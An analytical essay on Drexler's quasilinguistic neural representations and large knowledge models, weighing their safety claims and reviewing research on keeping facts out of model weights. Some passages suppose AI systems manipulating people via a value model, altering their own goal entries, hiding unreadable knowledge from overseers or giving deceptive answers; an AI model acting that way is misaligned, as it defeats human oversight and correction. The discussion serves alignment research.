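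Embeddings are also not guaranteed to behave like a lattice. In a lattice, merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A, merging a statement with itself changes nothing, and merging three statements gives the same result whichever pair is merged first. These rules matter especially in a shared corpus, since different services would add their statements in different orders. Drexler proposes adding lattice loss functions to training (a loss function measures the error that training reduces). Presumably these would penalise a network whenever its merges broke the rules. He also lists a lattice structure that emerges from training as a potential advantage of QNRs, but that is a hope about how trained networks will turn out.

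### The missing definition

Drexler's forum post defines QNRs as "vector-attributed graphs with quasilinguistic semantics", and says natural language is sometimes a useful point of reference for those semantics. One reader asked for a brief mathematical definition because they did not see how a syntax over embeddings could generalise formal logic and natural language.

The graph structure of a QNR is easy to make precise. One can write a QNR as G = (V, E, f, r), where V is a set of nodes, E is a set of links between them, f gives each node a list of d numbers, and r gives each link a type. The bridge graph and the map of yeast proteins both satisfy this definition. A graph with random numbers on its nodes does too, so excluding it depends on the requirement of "quasilinguistic semantics", for which the post gives no formula. In formal logic, explicit rules determine which expressions are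 well formed and which follow from which. With QNRs, training would determine this, perhaps differently in each system.

In the comments on *QNR Prospects* (2022), Bayesian Investor's blog review of the full report, one reader pictured a QNR as a network that detects a single concept, such as a cat in a video, and could not see how to get from there to a graph of a Wikipedia article. The reviewer replied that Drexler's rules for combining parts are much more general than those for the syntax trees of sentences, and pointed to section 8.1.2 of the report for hints, but admitted to seeing no clear answer to this kind of confusion. After reading the section, the reader understood more of the idea but still could not "crisply define it".

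Natural languages have no complete mathematical definition either, and people use them well enough. Drexler makes a similar point in the prospectus, noting that readers can follow his argument without understanding how a language gets its expressive capacity. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer who wants to build a system and see whether it works, but it is much less satisfactory for someone testing his forecast that QNRs will be widespread. Drexler holds that there is no sharp line between QNRs and representations already in use, so almost any system that links embeddings could count as a success for the forecast.

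The lack of a fixed meaning also causes problems as representations change. Another reader noted in a comment on the 2022 post that neither the post nor the prospectus mentions drift, although both natural languages and neural representations shift. If a corpus uses a shared list of embeddings, its stored numbers can't be interpreted without that list. Engineers who retrain the network that produces the embeddings therefore have to keep the old list, retranslate the corpus, or work out how to convert old embeddings into new ones.

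The reviewer Bayesian Investor had hoped that Wikipedia could become the standard corpus by adding a QNR to each of its widely used pages. This would require stable entries that editors could add one at a time. After looking into it, the reviewer suspected that adding concepts piecemeal would lower the quality, and that the work would need more central management than Wikipedia usually has. These doubts are tentative, since the reviewer claimed no expertise in how hard it would be to standardise embeddings.

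### Large knowledge models

In 2025 Drexler returned to the idea with the large knowledge model (LKM), a store of knowledge in latent space that records its sources and improves over time. Like the QNR corpus, the LKM holds knowledge in embeddings outside the models that use it, and machines add to it by comparing and combining what it contains.

In *LLMs and Beyond*, the unit of knowledge is now a bundle of embeddings, similar in form to the internal representations of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Bundles can still link to other bundles and to ordinary data, but the links run mostly between objects, and Drexler no longer focuses on the grammar inside a statement. The prospectus had called for new networks with a built-in bias towards quasilinguistic graphs. By 2025 Drexler could point to Transformers that compress text into embeddings or work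 with embeddings of whole sentences, though he still presents the LKM as a future possibility.

In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler's main complaint about text is that it loses meaning each time a system uses it to combine and restate knowledge. He compares this to quantisation noise, the error that comes from rounding to a limited set of values. A writer with a subtle thought has to settle for the nearest available words, a second writer rounds the result again, and the losses add up. The shared list in the 2021 design would also round meanings, though perhaps much more finely. An LKM that kept full embeddings would avoid this, but at 2,048 bytes per embedding, the bridge sentence would again take more than 14,000 bytes. The compression methods he cites therefore matter for storage as well as speed.

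A language model would use an LKM for RAG in latent space. Ordinary RAG gives the model plain text, which it has to interpret again for every question. An LKM would instead supply bundles that the Transformer could take in directly. The Transformer could also produce new bundles, and so write to the store in the same form that it reads. To an outside observer, the combination would look like one AI system with a long-term memory that can keep growing.

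#### Sources attached to each object

The language model's own embeddings exist only while it runs, and no one can attach a citation to them. An LKM would turn such embeddings into separate, lasting objects, each with a record of where it came from and how it was derived, called its provenance. People or programs could then add, remove or replace one object without disturbing the others. If the engineers withdrew a faulty inspection report, the authority could look up everything that cited it.

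Provenance would also cover conclusions that systems reach by reasoning. Suppose the authority's route planner concludes that a 36-tonne lorry cannot use the bridge, and stores this with links to the load limit and the lorry's weight. If the authority repairs the bridge and restores the 40-tonne limit, a program can follow the links backwards, find the conclusion and work it out again. Without the links, the old conclusion would remain in the store and appear to be an independent fact.

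Such chains of reasoning let knowledge accumulate, but errors accumulate too. If each step is right 98% of the time, a conclusion that depends on 20 steps has about a 67% chance of being free of mistakes in those steps. A person or system could use the record to find the steps behind a conclusion, but would still have to check them.

#### Agreement among independent sources

Drexler wants systems to improve an LKM by removing noise and seeking coherence. They would be guided by provenance, consensus and above all consilience, the convergence of evidence from independent and unrelated sources. Suppose three inspectors each report a wrong limit one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will be wrong one time in 1,000. If two of them copied the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten. Three documents agree in both cases, so the system needs their provenance to tell the cases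 apart.

The same reasoning applies to part of the bridge problem. The thousand old documents that give 40 tonnes may all go back to a single order, in which case they should count as one source. But the order was correct when the authority issued it, and the engineers' report concerns a later time. Counting the sources that agree can't show which limit applies today, so the store would need dates as well as sources.

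In Drexler's proposal, the builders of an LKM would model what people claim to know, together with the evidence, origins and controversies behind it, without having to decide what is true. He still expects this to favor true claims, and contrasts the broad and deep science of measuring the Earth's shape with the small body of information behind flat-earth theories. That example is easy because the false theory has so little evidence. In a field where most sources repeat the same unexamined mistake, a faithful record of their claims would repeat it too, unless someone had traced the claims to their common origin.

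Drexler expects many competing LKMs but thinks they would converge on a shared picture of reality. His evidence is that models from companies in the United States, Europe and China give similar answers to most factual questions. By his own standard, this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models learned from large, overlapping bodies of text. Their agreement partly reflects those shared sources.

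Competing stores might each have their own latent space, which again raises the question of compatibility. Drexler relies on spaces that systems can share or translate between, and he draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks trained on different data, or even on text and images, come to represent the world in similar ways. If it holds closely enough, different stores could exchange embeddings without the standard vocabulary that worried Bayesian Investor. A rough translation might be enough to find related material, but exchanging exact facts would require a much more precise one.

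Drexler notes that another proposal has the same name. It focuses on symbolic reasoning aided by language models, and he describes his own as related but quite different.

### Moving knowledge out of the parameters

Drexler made a broader prediction in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 essays in the series that includes both LKM essays. He writes that emerging advances promise to break the link between a model's size and the scope of its knowledge, as knowledge moves from opaque parameters into explicit, updatable representations grounded in sources. He expects training and use to become cheaper, performance to improve, or both. He gives no measurements for this, and the supporting note refers readers to the two LKM essays.

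The link would probably weaken rather than break. A model needs a good deal of knowledge to use a store at all. One that had never learned what a load limit is could do little with the entry for the bridge. In *LLMs and Beyond*, Drexler proposes separating most knowledge, but not all of it, from the machinery of reasoning.

Some knowledge might also move from the store back into a model. Drexler suggested in 2022 that a neural model could be trained on the contents of a QNR store so that it could handle common operations without consulting the store each time. This would reduce the compute needed for frequent lookups, but the model would need retraining after each correction to the store, like the added memory in *From Lookups to Lessons*.

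## Why would a shared, inspectable store make AI safer?

Drexler expects AI systems to keep knowledge in external stores because this will make them more capable, regardless of its effect on safety. He argued in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* that researchers trying to get AI systems to act as people intend should therefore study how such stores could help their work. He hoped the stores would improve interpretability (people can understand what a system knows), value learning (a system can learn what people care about) and corrigibility (people can correct a system).

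The post makes its case briefly and informally. Drexler states the claim about tracing conclusions to sources most directly in *Large Knowledge Models*, and he makes the point about limiting each service's knowledge in a reply to a comment on the 2022 post. Each claim depends partly on builders' design choices and partly on empirical premises that may be false whatever the builders choose.

| Claim | Design premises | Empirical premises |
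|---|---|---|
| 1. People can read knowledge that sits outside a model. | Builders put the knowledge in a store and train systems to keep its entries close to human language. | Training produces entries with separate meanings that people can recognise. |
| 2. People can trace a conclusion to the entries and sources behind it. | The store records sources and steps of reasoning. | The system really used the entries that the record names. |
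| 3. An edit to the store corrects every system that relies on it, without retraining. | The systems share the store, and operators control who can change it. | The systems follow the store when it contradicts their weights. |
| 4. Learning from vetted knowledge is safer than learning by trial in the world. | Someone checks entries before systems use them. | The checks catch dangerous errors, and the store covers most of what systems need to learn. |
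| 5. A store built from human writing can inform models of human values. | Builders include suitable writing and make systems consult the resulting models. | What people write is a good enough guide to what they want, even in new situations. |
| 6. Each service can have only the knowledge its task needs. | Operators limit what each service can hold and look up. | Limited services can compete with general ones and cannot infer much of what operators withhold. |

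### How much could people read?

Drexler expects that a system that writes its knowledge as nodes and links will tend to give each part a distinct meaning, and he thinks training could strengthen this tendency. In the easiest case, a graph would follow the meaning of a sentence so closely that a program could translate it into English with some loss. Other graphs would have no close English equivalent, but people could explain them in outline with a diagram or a demonstration. In what he calls the worst plausible case, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but its content would be "substantially opaque".

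In that case, a clerk at the road authority could see that an entry concerned the bridge, but not whether it gave a limit of 30 or 40 tonnes. This would still help someone who monitors which topics a route planner looks up, and the clerk could follow the entry's link to read the engineers' report. But nobody can safely edit an entry they can't read. The clerk would have to delete it and have a machine translate the corrected report into a new entry, which works only for entries that came from a document. A conclusion that machines had reached by themselves from other opaque entries would have no readable original.

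Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the full QNR report on his blog Bayesian Investor, was more hopeful about reading large stores. He expected that finding a particular belief inside a network like GPT-3 would get harder roughly in proportion to the network's knowledge. In a QNR store, he guessed, the difficulty of understanding one concept would grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. If so, going from a million concepts to a billion would make the task 1,000 times harder in the network but at most about 1.5 times harder in the store. His guess covers only single concepts, and a person would still need a long time to check a decision that depends on a thousand entries, even if every entry were clear.

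Drexler also does not think human language would guarantee readability. In a remark collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he agreed that AI systems could use the forms of human language in ways people could not interpret. He expected capable systems to be able to explain one another's messages, whether in words or in vectors, but thought it "unwise to rely on" this ability.

### Correction and vetting

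Drexler values edits to a store because they do not depend on the experiences and rewards of the systems that use it. Even if the authority's route planner learned in training that the route over the bridge scores well for speed, engineers can edit the bridge's load limit in the store without changing the planner.

This is a weaker property than corrigibility as alignment researchers usually define it. Drexler's post borrows their definition, under which a corrigible agent does not interfere when people try to correct it, even if its goals seem to give it a reason to. Editing the store corrects what a system takes to be true about the world, but can leave its objective unchanged. A planner with the right load limit might still send a 36-tonne lorry over the bridge if its objective counted a late delivery as worse than a damaged bridge. McCluskey raised a related problem when he asked what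 would happen once a general system could change the store's description of its own goal. Operators can deny services permission to change such entries, but the proposals leave open the empirical question of whether those permissions would hold against a very capable system.

Editing the store also affects only systems that consult it when they act, so a model that has trained on its contents and works without it would not change.

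The case for vetted knowledge is that it could help AI systems avoid dangerous trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. A system that had to discover a bridge's load limit this way might do so by overloading the bridge. Drexler would have agents draw on science, history and experiments in closed test environments instead. He said that having independent agents learn in the wild to maximise a general reward "seems like a bad idea".

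Drexler's argument is convincing for facts but much less so for skills. People don't learn to drive just by reading, and he accepts that systems that act skilfully will need neural networks whose contents may be opaque. These systems would still learn some things by trial and error, although much of this could happen in simulation.

Vetting also takes a lot of work. A corpus with as much text as GPT-3's training data would hold about 21 billion statements the length of the bridge sentence. If 10,000 people each checked one statement a minute for 2,000 hours a year, they would need nearly 18 years. Machines would therefore have to do most of the checking, and people would have to decide how far to trust the machines' results. Human checkers would probably be most useful on entries where a mistake could kill someone, such as load limits.

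### A model of human values

Drexler's most ambitious claim is that a store could help AI systems learn what people want. Many expected alignment problems come from the difficulty of specifying human preferences, but people have already written a great deal about those preferences. He lists history, news, fiction, legal codes, court records and philosophy among the useful sources. Systems that could read and integrate these sources might build models of law and ethics, and models that predict what people generally care about.

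1. Builders collect descriptions of actions and situations, paired with descriptions of how people reacted.
2. They train a model to predict the second from the first. Online sources hold plenty of examples, since people enjoy giving their opinions.
3. People test the model with hypothetical cases and try to provoke inappropriate answers.
4. An agent that is choosing between actions predicts the outcome of each and uses the model to assess how the outcomes would affect people.

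The model should preserve disagreement rather than force every preference into one ranking. Suppose the authority could close the bridge for repairs on weekdays, at weekends or at night. Almost everyone might prefer night work to weekday closures, while hauliers prefer nights to weekends and people who live beside the bridge prefer weekends to nights. An accurate model would show this conflict, and someone with the power to settle it would have to do so.

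Drexler would keep the model fixed while agents use it but allow later revisions. A system that learned continually from people's reactions could end up manipulating them if that were the easiest way to get good reactions. A model trained on existing text can't influence the reactions it learns from. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent could still test a thousand versions of a message on the fixed model and send the one with the best predicted reaction. Preventing that would require limits on the agent.

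The empirical premise that writing is a good guide to what people want has obvious weaknesses. Drexler concedes that there are deep questions about how people's writing relates to what they mean, what they think, and what they would think after more reflection. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* also states that training text contains falsehoods, offensive language and private information, so a model that merely learns to reproduce such text is misaligned with what people want from the model.

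Drexler's proposal avoids part of this problem because his value model predicts people's reactions instead of imitating them. If the model accurately predicts that some readers will respond to a story with prejudice, it has succeeded. But an agent that uses the prediction still needs to know how much weight the prejudice deserves, and no amount of text about reactions can settle that.

Law may offer better guidance here, because legislatures and courts have procedures for turning disagreement into a decision. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI learn to follow the spirit of the law while only humans write it. The proposal's advocates think this would reduce the risk only if researchers found ways to validate an AI system's understanding of the law as its abilities grew.

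A model of human values also does not make an agent care about them. McCluskey had rejected the common argument that alignment will be easy because a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand what people want. He thought an AI at the start of its learning would be too primitive to grasp a goal such as "do what humans want", so developers would have to give it some other goal first and replace it at the right moment. A rich store could remove this particular difficulty, since a new system could start with a description of the world detailed enough for the goal to refer to. McCluskey was not at all confident that this would work, and wrote that he had gone from assuming the approach was hopeless to feeling confused.

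### Would unreadable knowledge move elsewhere?

All six claims are weaker if a system keeps its most important knowledge outside the store. A commenter on *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* argued, under the heading "conservation of computation", that powerful systems would do this.

1. Left to itself, a powerful learner would represent the world in a complicated way, with no simple graph structure.
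2. Suppose engineers require it to use simple graphs made of pieces that people understand.
3. Suppose also that it can still do everything it could do before.
4. Then the complicated processing is probably still going on, as implicit knowledge in parts of the system that the engineers did not constrain.

The commenter added that the constraint would become less useful as learning algorithms got stronger, but that QNRs still seemed valuable as a rough picture of what an AI knows.

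The argument holds only if some useful knowledge has no readable equivalent. A short entry can hold everything there is to know about a load limit. But suppose the road authority has a network that forecasts which bridges will need repair. The store holds inspectors' findings about corrosion, but the network has also learned to recognise patterns in the bridges' vibrations that no engineer has a name for, which improves its forecasts. An engineer who read only the store would think the forecasts were based on corrosion alone.

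Drexler replied that he did not understand the phrase "conservation of computation", but he agreed that the distribution of computing, learning and capacity affects where knowledge ends up. He mainly objected to the picture of one agent, an "it" that uses a search algorithm. He had made a similar objection in the 2019 report and traced the picture to an idealised model of human decision makers.

In the reply, he pointed out that driving, housecleaning and factory management call for different skills, which separate systems can learn in parallel, and that a system would learn little about quantum physics from any of these jobs. Builders could give each system enough resources for its task but not orders of magnitude more, and the system could pass hard problems to cloud services. He did not deny that such systems would hold opaque knowledge of their own, but he expected it to complement the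 store, not replace it.

The point about capacity is a good one, since a small network that plans lorry routes has no room for a hidden theory of human politics. But the commenter's objection does not require an agent. The search algorithm in it can be ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. If vibration patterns improve the forecasts, training will put them into the forecaster, however narrow its task and however many other services there are. Drexler's reply therefore gives a reason to expect many small pockets of unreadable knowledge, each tied to one task, but it does not show that such knowledge would disappear. Small pockets would be considerably less dangerous than one large pocket that covers everything.

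The safety benefit of a shared store depends on the services actually being small. In *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a forum discussion of OpenAI's GPT-4, one participant argued that the millions of AIs in use are copies of a few models, so that in the sense that matters there are only a handful. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay that circulated in 2025, emphasises that a single AI product may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Both descriptions can be accurate. But a service's hidden knowledge depends more on its weights than on how long a copy runs, so a permit checker built on a large general model would not count as small.

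Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks that if AI is divided into services, either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, or one of them has enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler answered that Soares had confused the services model with Drexler's separate argument about preventing highly capable systems from colluding, which does not assume any limit on intelligence. That correction is fair, but it means that for the most capable systems, safety would have to come from deliberate differences between systems rather than limits on knowledge. Drexler thinks these differences make it hard for systems to cooperate against people. He accepted that copies of one model are a special problem, because they give identical and possibly deceptive answers to identical inputs. A store whose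 writers and checkers were all copies of one model would have the same weakness.

#### Room inside the entries

The store itself could also contain knowledge that people can't read. An embedding of 1,024 two-byte numbers can hold 16,384 bits. A program that translates it into the nearest of 16.8 million known concepts conveys only 24 bits. Much of the rest may be noise, but a network could learn to use it, and a person reading the translation would not notice.

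Drexler's 2021 idea of a shared list of embeddings would close most of this gap, but the richer embeddings he favoured in 2025 would reopen it. This is because translating vectors into words largely loses the subtle meanings that are supposed to make vectors better than words.

Builders could measure how much the English translations of the entries leave out. They would give a second model only the translations and compare its results with those of a service that reads the vectors. If the two performed about equally well, people reading the translations could see nearly everything in the store that mattered to the task. A wide difference would show that the service was using information that the translations missed.

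#### Readable plans

Drexler answers the objection better in a later proposal, the open agency model, in which people direct many AI systems with separate roles. Systems that make plans must put them in an external form that people can interpret, and their tasks have limits on time and budget. The bridge forecaster could then keep using its vibration patterns, as long as it gave the engineers its advice as a proposal they could examine, such as closing the bridge for a week and inspecting certain girders.

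This arrangement can work even when an AI system has hidden knowledge, as long as people can judge its proposals without that knowledge. They usually can for a bridge inspection, because engineers will soon see whether the girders are sound. Judging a plan is harder when its effects take years to appear, or when the system that wrote it knows far more about the consequences than the reviewers do. In those cases, a shared store could help by giving the reviewers, and the AI systems that assist them, much of the planner's knowledge.

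### The same knowledge for agents

A shared knowledge store would help reckless builders as well as cautious ones. McCluskey saw the QNR approach as a way for the AI industry to create more value without making its software more agent-like, which could in principle remove the need for riskier designs. But he thought it would also be likely to speed up learning in any agent-like systems that were built, so safety would depend heavily on whether researchers wanted to build them.

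In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler writes that better knowledge can accelerate war and job displacement as well as medicine. He would still bet on it leading to better outcomes, because people would better understand their options and the consequences of their actions. His prospectus for the Future of Humanity Institute lists, among the possible applications, agents that reason at a high level about actions, consequences and human preferences. An agent that can use a value model to predict how people will react to an action can avoid harming them, but it can also work out how to provoke the reaction it wants.

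McCluskey later judged that the proposal might speed up AI capabilities modestly and help alignment somewhat more. He also guessed that other researchers would probably arrive at similar ideas whatever he did. If he is right, publicising the ideas does little harm, but promoting stores in general also does less good. Advocates could still influence what kind of store developers build, especially whether its entries have sources and readable translations and whether its operators control access. Drexler's case for differential technology development (deliberately advancing safer technologies first) is strongest for these features, since a developer who wanted only capability might leave them out.

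McCluskey thought that a widely available corpus could make the leading AI systems more equal, which would make it less likely that one of them dominates the rest. But wide access can reduce the operator's control over the store. An operator who runs it as a service can record requests, refuse some of them and correct entries for everyone. Once a developer has downloaded the whole store, the operator can no longer see what that developer's agents look up or correct the developer's copy.

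## Do models hold less knowledge when they can look things up?

Connecting a trained model to a store does not remove knowledge from its weights. Keeping knowledge out of the weights requires changing how the model is trained, and researchers who have tried this have had partial success with small models and simple facts.

Drexler claimed in 2019 that a system will not develop a capability it can get from an efficient outside resource. This applies only if the resource is available during training. Since then, researchers have trained models to use a lookup tool, excluded looked-up facts from the training loss, and deleted a whole subject from the training text.

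### Why ordinary training rewards memorising

In ordinary pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text includes the sentence "The load limit of the bridge is 40 tonnes." A model with no information about the bridge might give "40" a probability of 0.05, which adds 3.0 to the loss. If it memorises the sentence and raises the probability to 0.95, the same token adds only 0.05. This reduction counts the same as an equal reduction from better grammar. The formula has no term for the road authority's database, which also contains the figure.

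There is also little pressure for models to hold less knowledge. The developer fixes the number of weights in advance, so leaving some unused has no benefit. Better training methods may not reduce the space that facts need either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual recall, divides a model's weights into those for facts, skills and language. More efficient methods can shrink the shares for skills and language, but the facts still need at least as much space as their information content. A developer can use the space saved to build a smaller model or to fit in more facts. Estimating size from factual recall would make little sense if today's models kept their facts elsewhere.

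### Early models with a built-in search

Khandelwal and colleagues introduced kNN-LM in 2020, using the training text itself as the store. To predict each word, the system finds the places in that text where the preceding words most resemble the current ones, and uses the words that followed in those places to adjust the model's own prediction. The store is added after the model's ordinary training, so the weights hold as much knowledge as they did before.

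kNN-LM nevertheless predicts better than the same model alone, even when the store contains only text that the model has already trained on. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, traced the improvement to three technical differences, among them the way the system represents the preceding words. They built what they had learned into an ordinary model and improved its results without any search. At least some of the benefit therefore came from better prediction and had nothing to do with where the knowledge was.

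RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues published in 2022, comes closer to Drexler's condition because the model trains with the search running. The network reads the fetched passages in its lower layers, so it should be able to combine them with its own processing more thoroughly than kNN-LM can. However, according to *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), the passages seem to help mostly where their wording overlaps with the text the model has to predict. Training also still scores RETRO on every token. When the search misses a fact, a model that has memorised it gets a lower loss, so some of the pressure to memorise remains.

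### How many facts before a model learns to look them up?

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) compared models that store facts in their weights with models that query a database. They proved that a model answering from its weights alone needs at least as much storage as it would take to write the facts down.

The proof is a counting argument. A model with P weights of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms. If the model has to be able to learn any possible set of facts, there must be at least one form for each set. For N people with several attributes each, where V₁ is the number of possible values of the first attribute and so on, this gives:

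P ≥ (N / b) × (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + …)

Houliston and colleagues tested the result on invented people with four attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.8 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.0 |
| Current address | 213 | 7.7 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.6 |
| All four | | 31.2 |

Storing the facts about ten thousand such people takes 312,000 bits. Earlier measurements suggest that language models store about two bits of fact per weight, so the minimum would be 156,000 weights. In the experiments, the smallest models that recalled 95% of the facts had about 8 weights per fact plus about 5,000 more, which comes to about 331,000 weights for ten thousand people, roughly twice the minimum.

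Models need less room to store related facts. When the researchers gave members of a family the same birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could learn the same number of facts. This makes the bound less severe for real knowledge, which is full of such patterns, but facts like a bridge's load limit or a person's date of birth mostly have to be stored in full.

A model with a database can avoid the bound. Houliston and colleagues proved that a network of at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people if it does four things:

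1. It works out from the question which attribute the user wants.
2. It writes the start of a database query for that attribute.
3. It copies the person's name from the question into the query.
4. It copies the value that the database returns into the answer.

The size of this network depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people, so adding a million people would require no more weights. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will produce it.

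Their experiments show that models sometimes memorise facts they could look up. They trained very small networks, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights, to query a database before answering. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the networks memorised the people in the database, and on a new database with different people they did worse than a network that always gave the same answer. With more facts, they learned a general way of querying that also worked on new databases. Beyond about 1,000 facts, the size of network needed also stopped growing as facts were added.

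This counts against the simple form of Drexler's claim, since these networks had an efficient resource throughout their training. It also matters for narrow services. A road authority with 200 bridges and four facts about each has only 800 facts, so a small model trained on its database might well memorize them. The figure of 1,000 applies to these tiny networks and probably not to larger ones, but an engineer can run the same check by giving the model a different database and seeing whether its answers change.

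Houliston and colleagues trained existing language models, with between 135 million and 8 billion weights, either to memorise between 500 and 50,000 new facts or to look them up. Memorising lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test in which they choose the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday situation. The smaller models' scores fell most, but the larger models' scores also fell beyond about 10,000 facts. The models trained to look facts up kept almost all of their ability, and they learned the right form of query in fewer than 20 training steps.

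This is a strong argument for using a store to add knowledge. Odonnat (2026) summed up the results in a talk as "Better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts." But the same experiments give little hope that a store will remove knowledge from a model that has already trained. With the lookup, the new training barely shifted the probabilities that each model gave to its next tokens, so the models presumably kept nearly everything they knew, including whatever their developers would rather they had never learned. The paper's later title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, accurately describes the finding, which is about room for more facts.

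### Leaving looked-up facts out of the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University changed the training loss. Their paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, described language models that learn from the start of training to look up specific facts. The title of the conference version (2026) replaces "Large" with "Limited", which fits better because the models are meant to remember less.

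The training data were about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, which the group prepared in four steps.

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769.
2. A second model flagged marks that were badly formed, too specific or unsupported by the text, and the group discarded the worst tenth.
3. A third model, with 8 billion weights, learned from the cleaned examples and marked the whole corpus. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
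4. The group inserted a lookup before each marked fact in the text.

A sentence about the bridge would then read, "The bridge can carry (look up: bridge, load limit → 30 tonnes) 30 tonnes." The new loss is the ordinary one with a switch mₜ for each token:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The switch is 0 for the value that the database returns and 1 for nearly everything else. Training therefore does not reward the model for predicting the first "30 tonnes". It does reward the model for writing the right query and for giving the second "30 tonnes" a high probability, which the model can do by copying the first. This removes most of the pressure to memorise the number.

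Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 million to 382 million weights, and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size that learned from the same text without lookups. FactScore is the share of statements in model-written biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, a model completes short factual statements, and an answer counts as right if the missing word is among the first five the model produces.

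| Model | FactScore (%) | T-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited memory model, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same limited memory model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The limited memory model scored 50.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 22.7% for its matched counterpart and 29.2% for Llama 2. The two kinds of model did about equally well on five tests of general language understanding.

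The comparison with Llama 2 favors the smaller model, which had a database while Llama 2 answered from memory. A small model with ordinary RAG is a fairer comparison. The group gave a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each question. It scored 20.1% on FactScore and 37.5% on PopQA, below the 23.9% and 52.0% of a limited memory model of the same size. On T-REx the RAG system scored higher, 75.8% to 58.7%, probably because the test takes its statements word for word from Wikipedia, where a search finds them easily.

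The scores with the database switched off test Drexler's claim most directly, and they partly support it. On T-REx, the limited memory model scored 13.5 points below its ordinary counterpart, so it had apparently stored less. But it still completed 38.5% of the statements. Some of those were probably guesses from context, since few professions are likely to follow "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian". Others must be facts that the marking missed or that training taught in some other way, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights. On FactScore the gap was only 1.2 points, but this is weak evidence because the ordinary model got so few of the facts right. A model that has always had a database may also do badly without one because the situation is unfamiliar.

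The size of the database helps explain why such small models gain so much. At the roughly 8 weights per fact that Houliston and colleagues measured, 54.6 million facts would take about 440 million weights, more than the largest of these models has. Real facts repeat and resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but a model of this size still cannot store them all.

#### Deleting a fact

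If a fact exists only in the database, deleting the entry should make the system forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They used the lookup method to teach a model with one billion weights about the authors, then deleted the entries for ten of them (5%). A statistical test could not distinguish the edited system from one that had never learned about those ten. The system kept its knowledge of the other authors and its general ability. Methods that try to remove facts from an ordinary model by further training either failed to remove them or did some damage to the rest.

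This is what the road authority's clerk would want, but the test was made easier by its use of fictional authors, whom the model could not have read about during its earlier, ordinary pretraining. Deleting an entry worked because no second copy existed. For a real bridge that appears in a thousand old documents, someone would have had to mark the load limit in every one before training. A single unmarked sentence would make the model only slightly more likely to memorise the figure, but a few hundred could teach it.

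Failed lookups are useful too, because the operator can see when a limited memory model requests something the database lacks. An ordinary model with RAG tends to answer from its weights instead, without any sign that it has done so.

#### How much to move out

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether some facts are better left in the weights. They briefly trained an ordinary model and a limited memory model, compared their losses on each fact, and ranked the facts by how much the lookup helped. They then trained models that looked up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent of the facts. Models that looked up more facts made better predictions and wrote more accurate biographies, with no loss of general understanding.

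This seems to conflict with the expectation that a model should learn common facts and look up only rare ones. However, the comparison does not include the cost of lookups, which add tokens to every answer and so make training and use more expensive.

These results don't settle the question for large models, because the training text was only about a hundredth the size of GPT-3's and the method requires another model to mark facts throughout the text. More seriously, the method works only for facts that fit the form of entity, relation and value, so the knowledge that people would find hardest to inspect stays in the weights. For example, it could move a bridge's load limit into a database, but not the vibration patterns that help a network predict which bridges will need repair.

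### Removing a subject from the training text

Developers can also keep a subject out of the weights by deleting the text that teaches it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used harmless questions as a proxy for this knowledge and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each.

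Their filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. More than 90% of the documents were not flagged and needed no further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the flagged documents were actually about the subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

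The filtering removed a lot of text for one subject, and much of it was harmless. In the final stage of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cleared nearly half of those, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the researchers saw no decline on tests of general knowledge and common sense outside biology.

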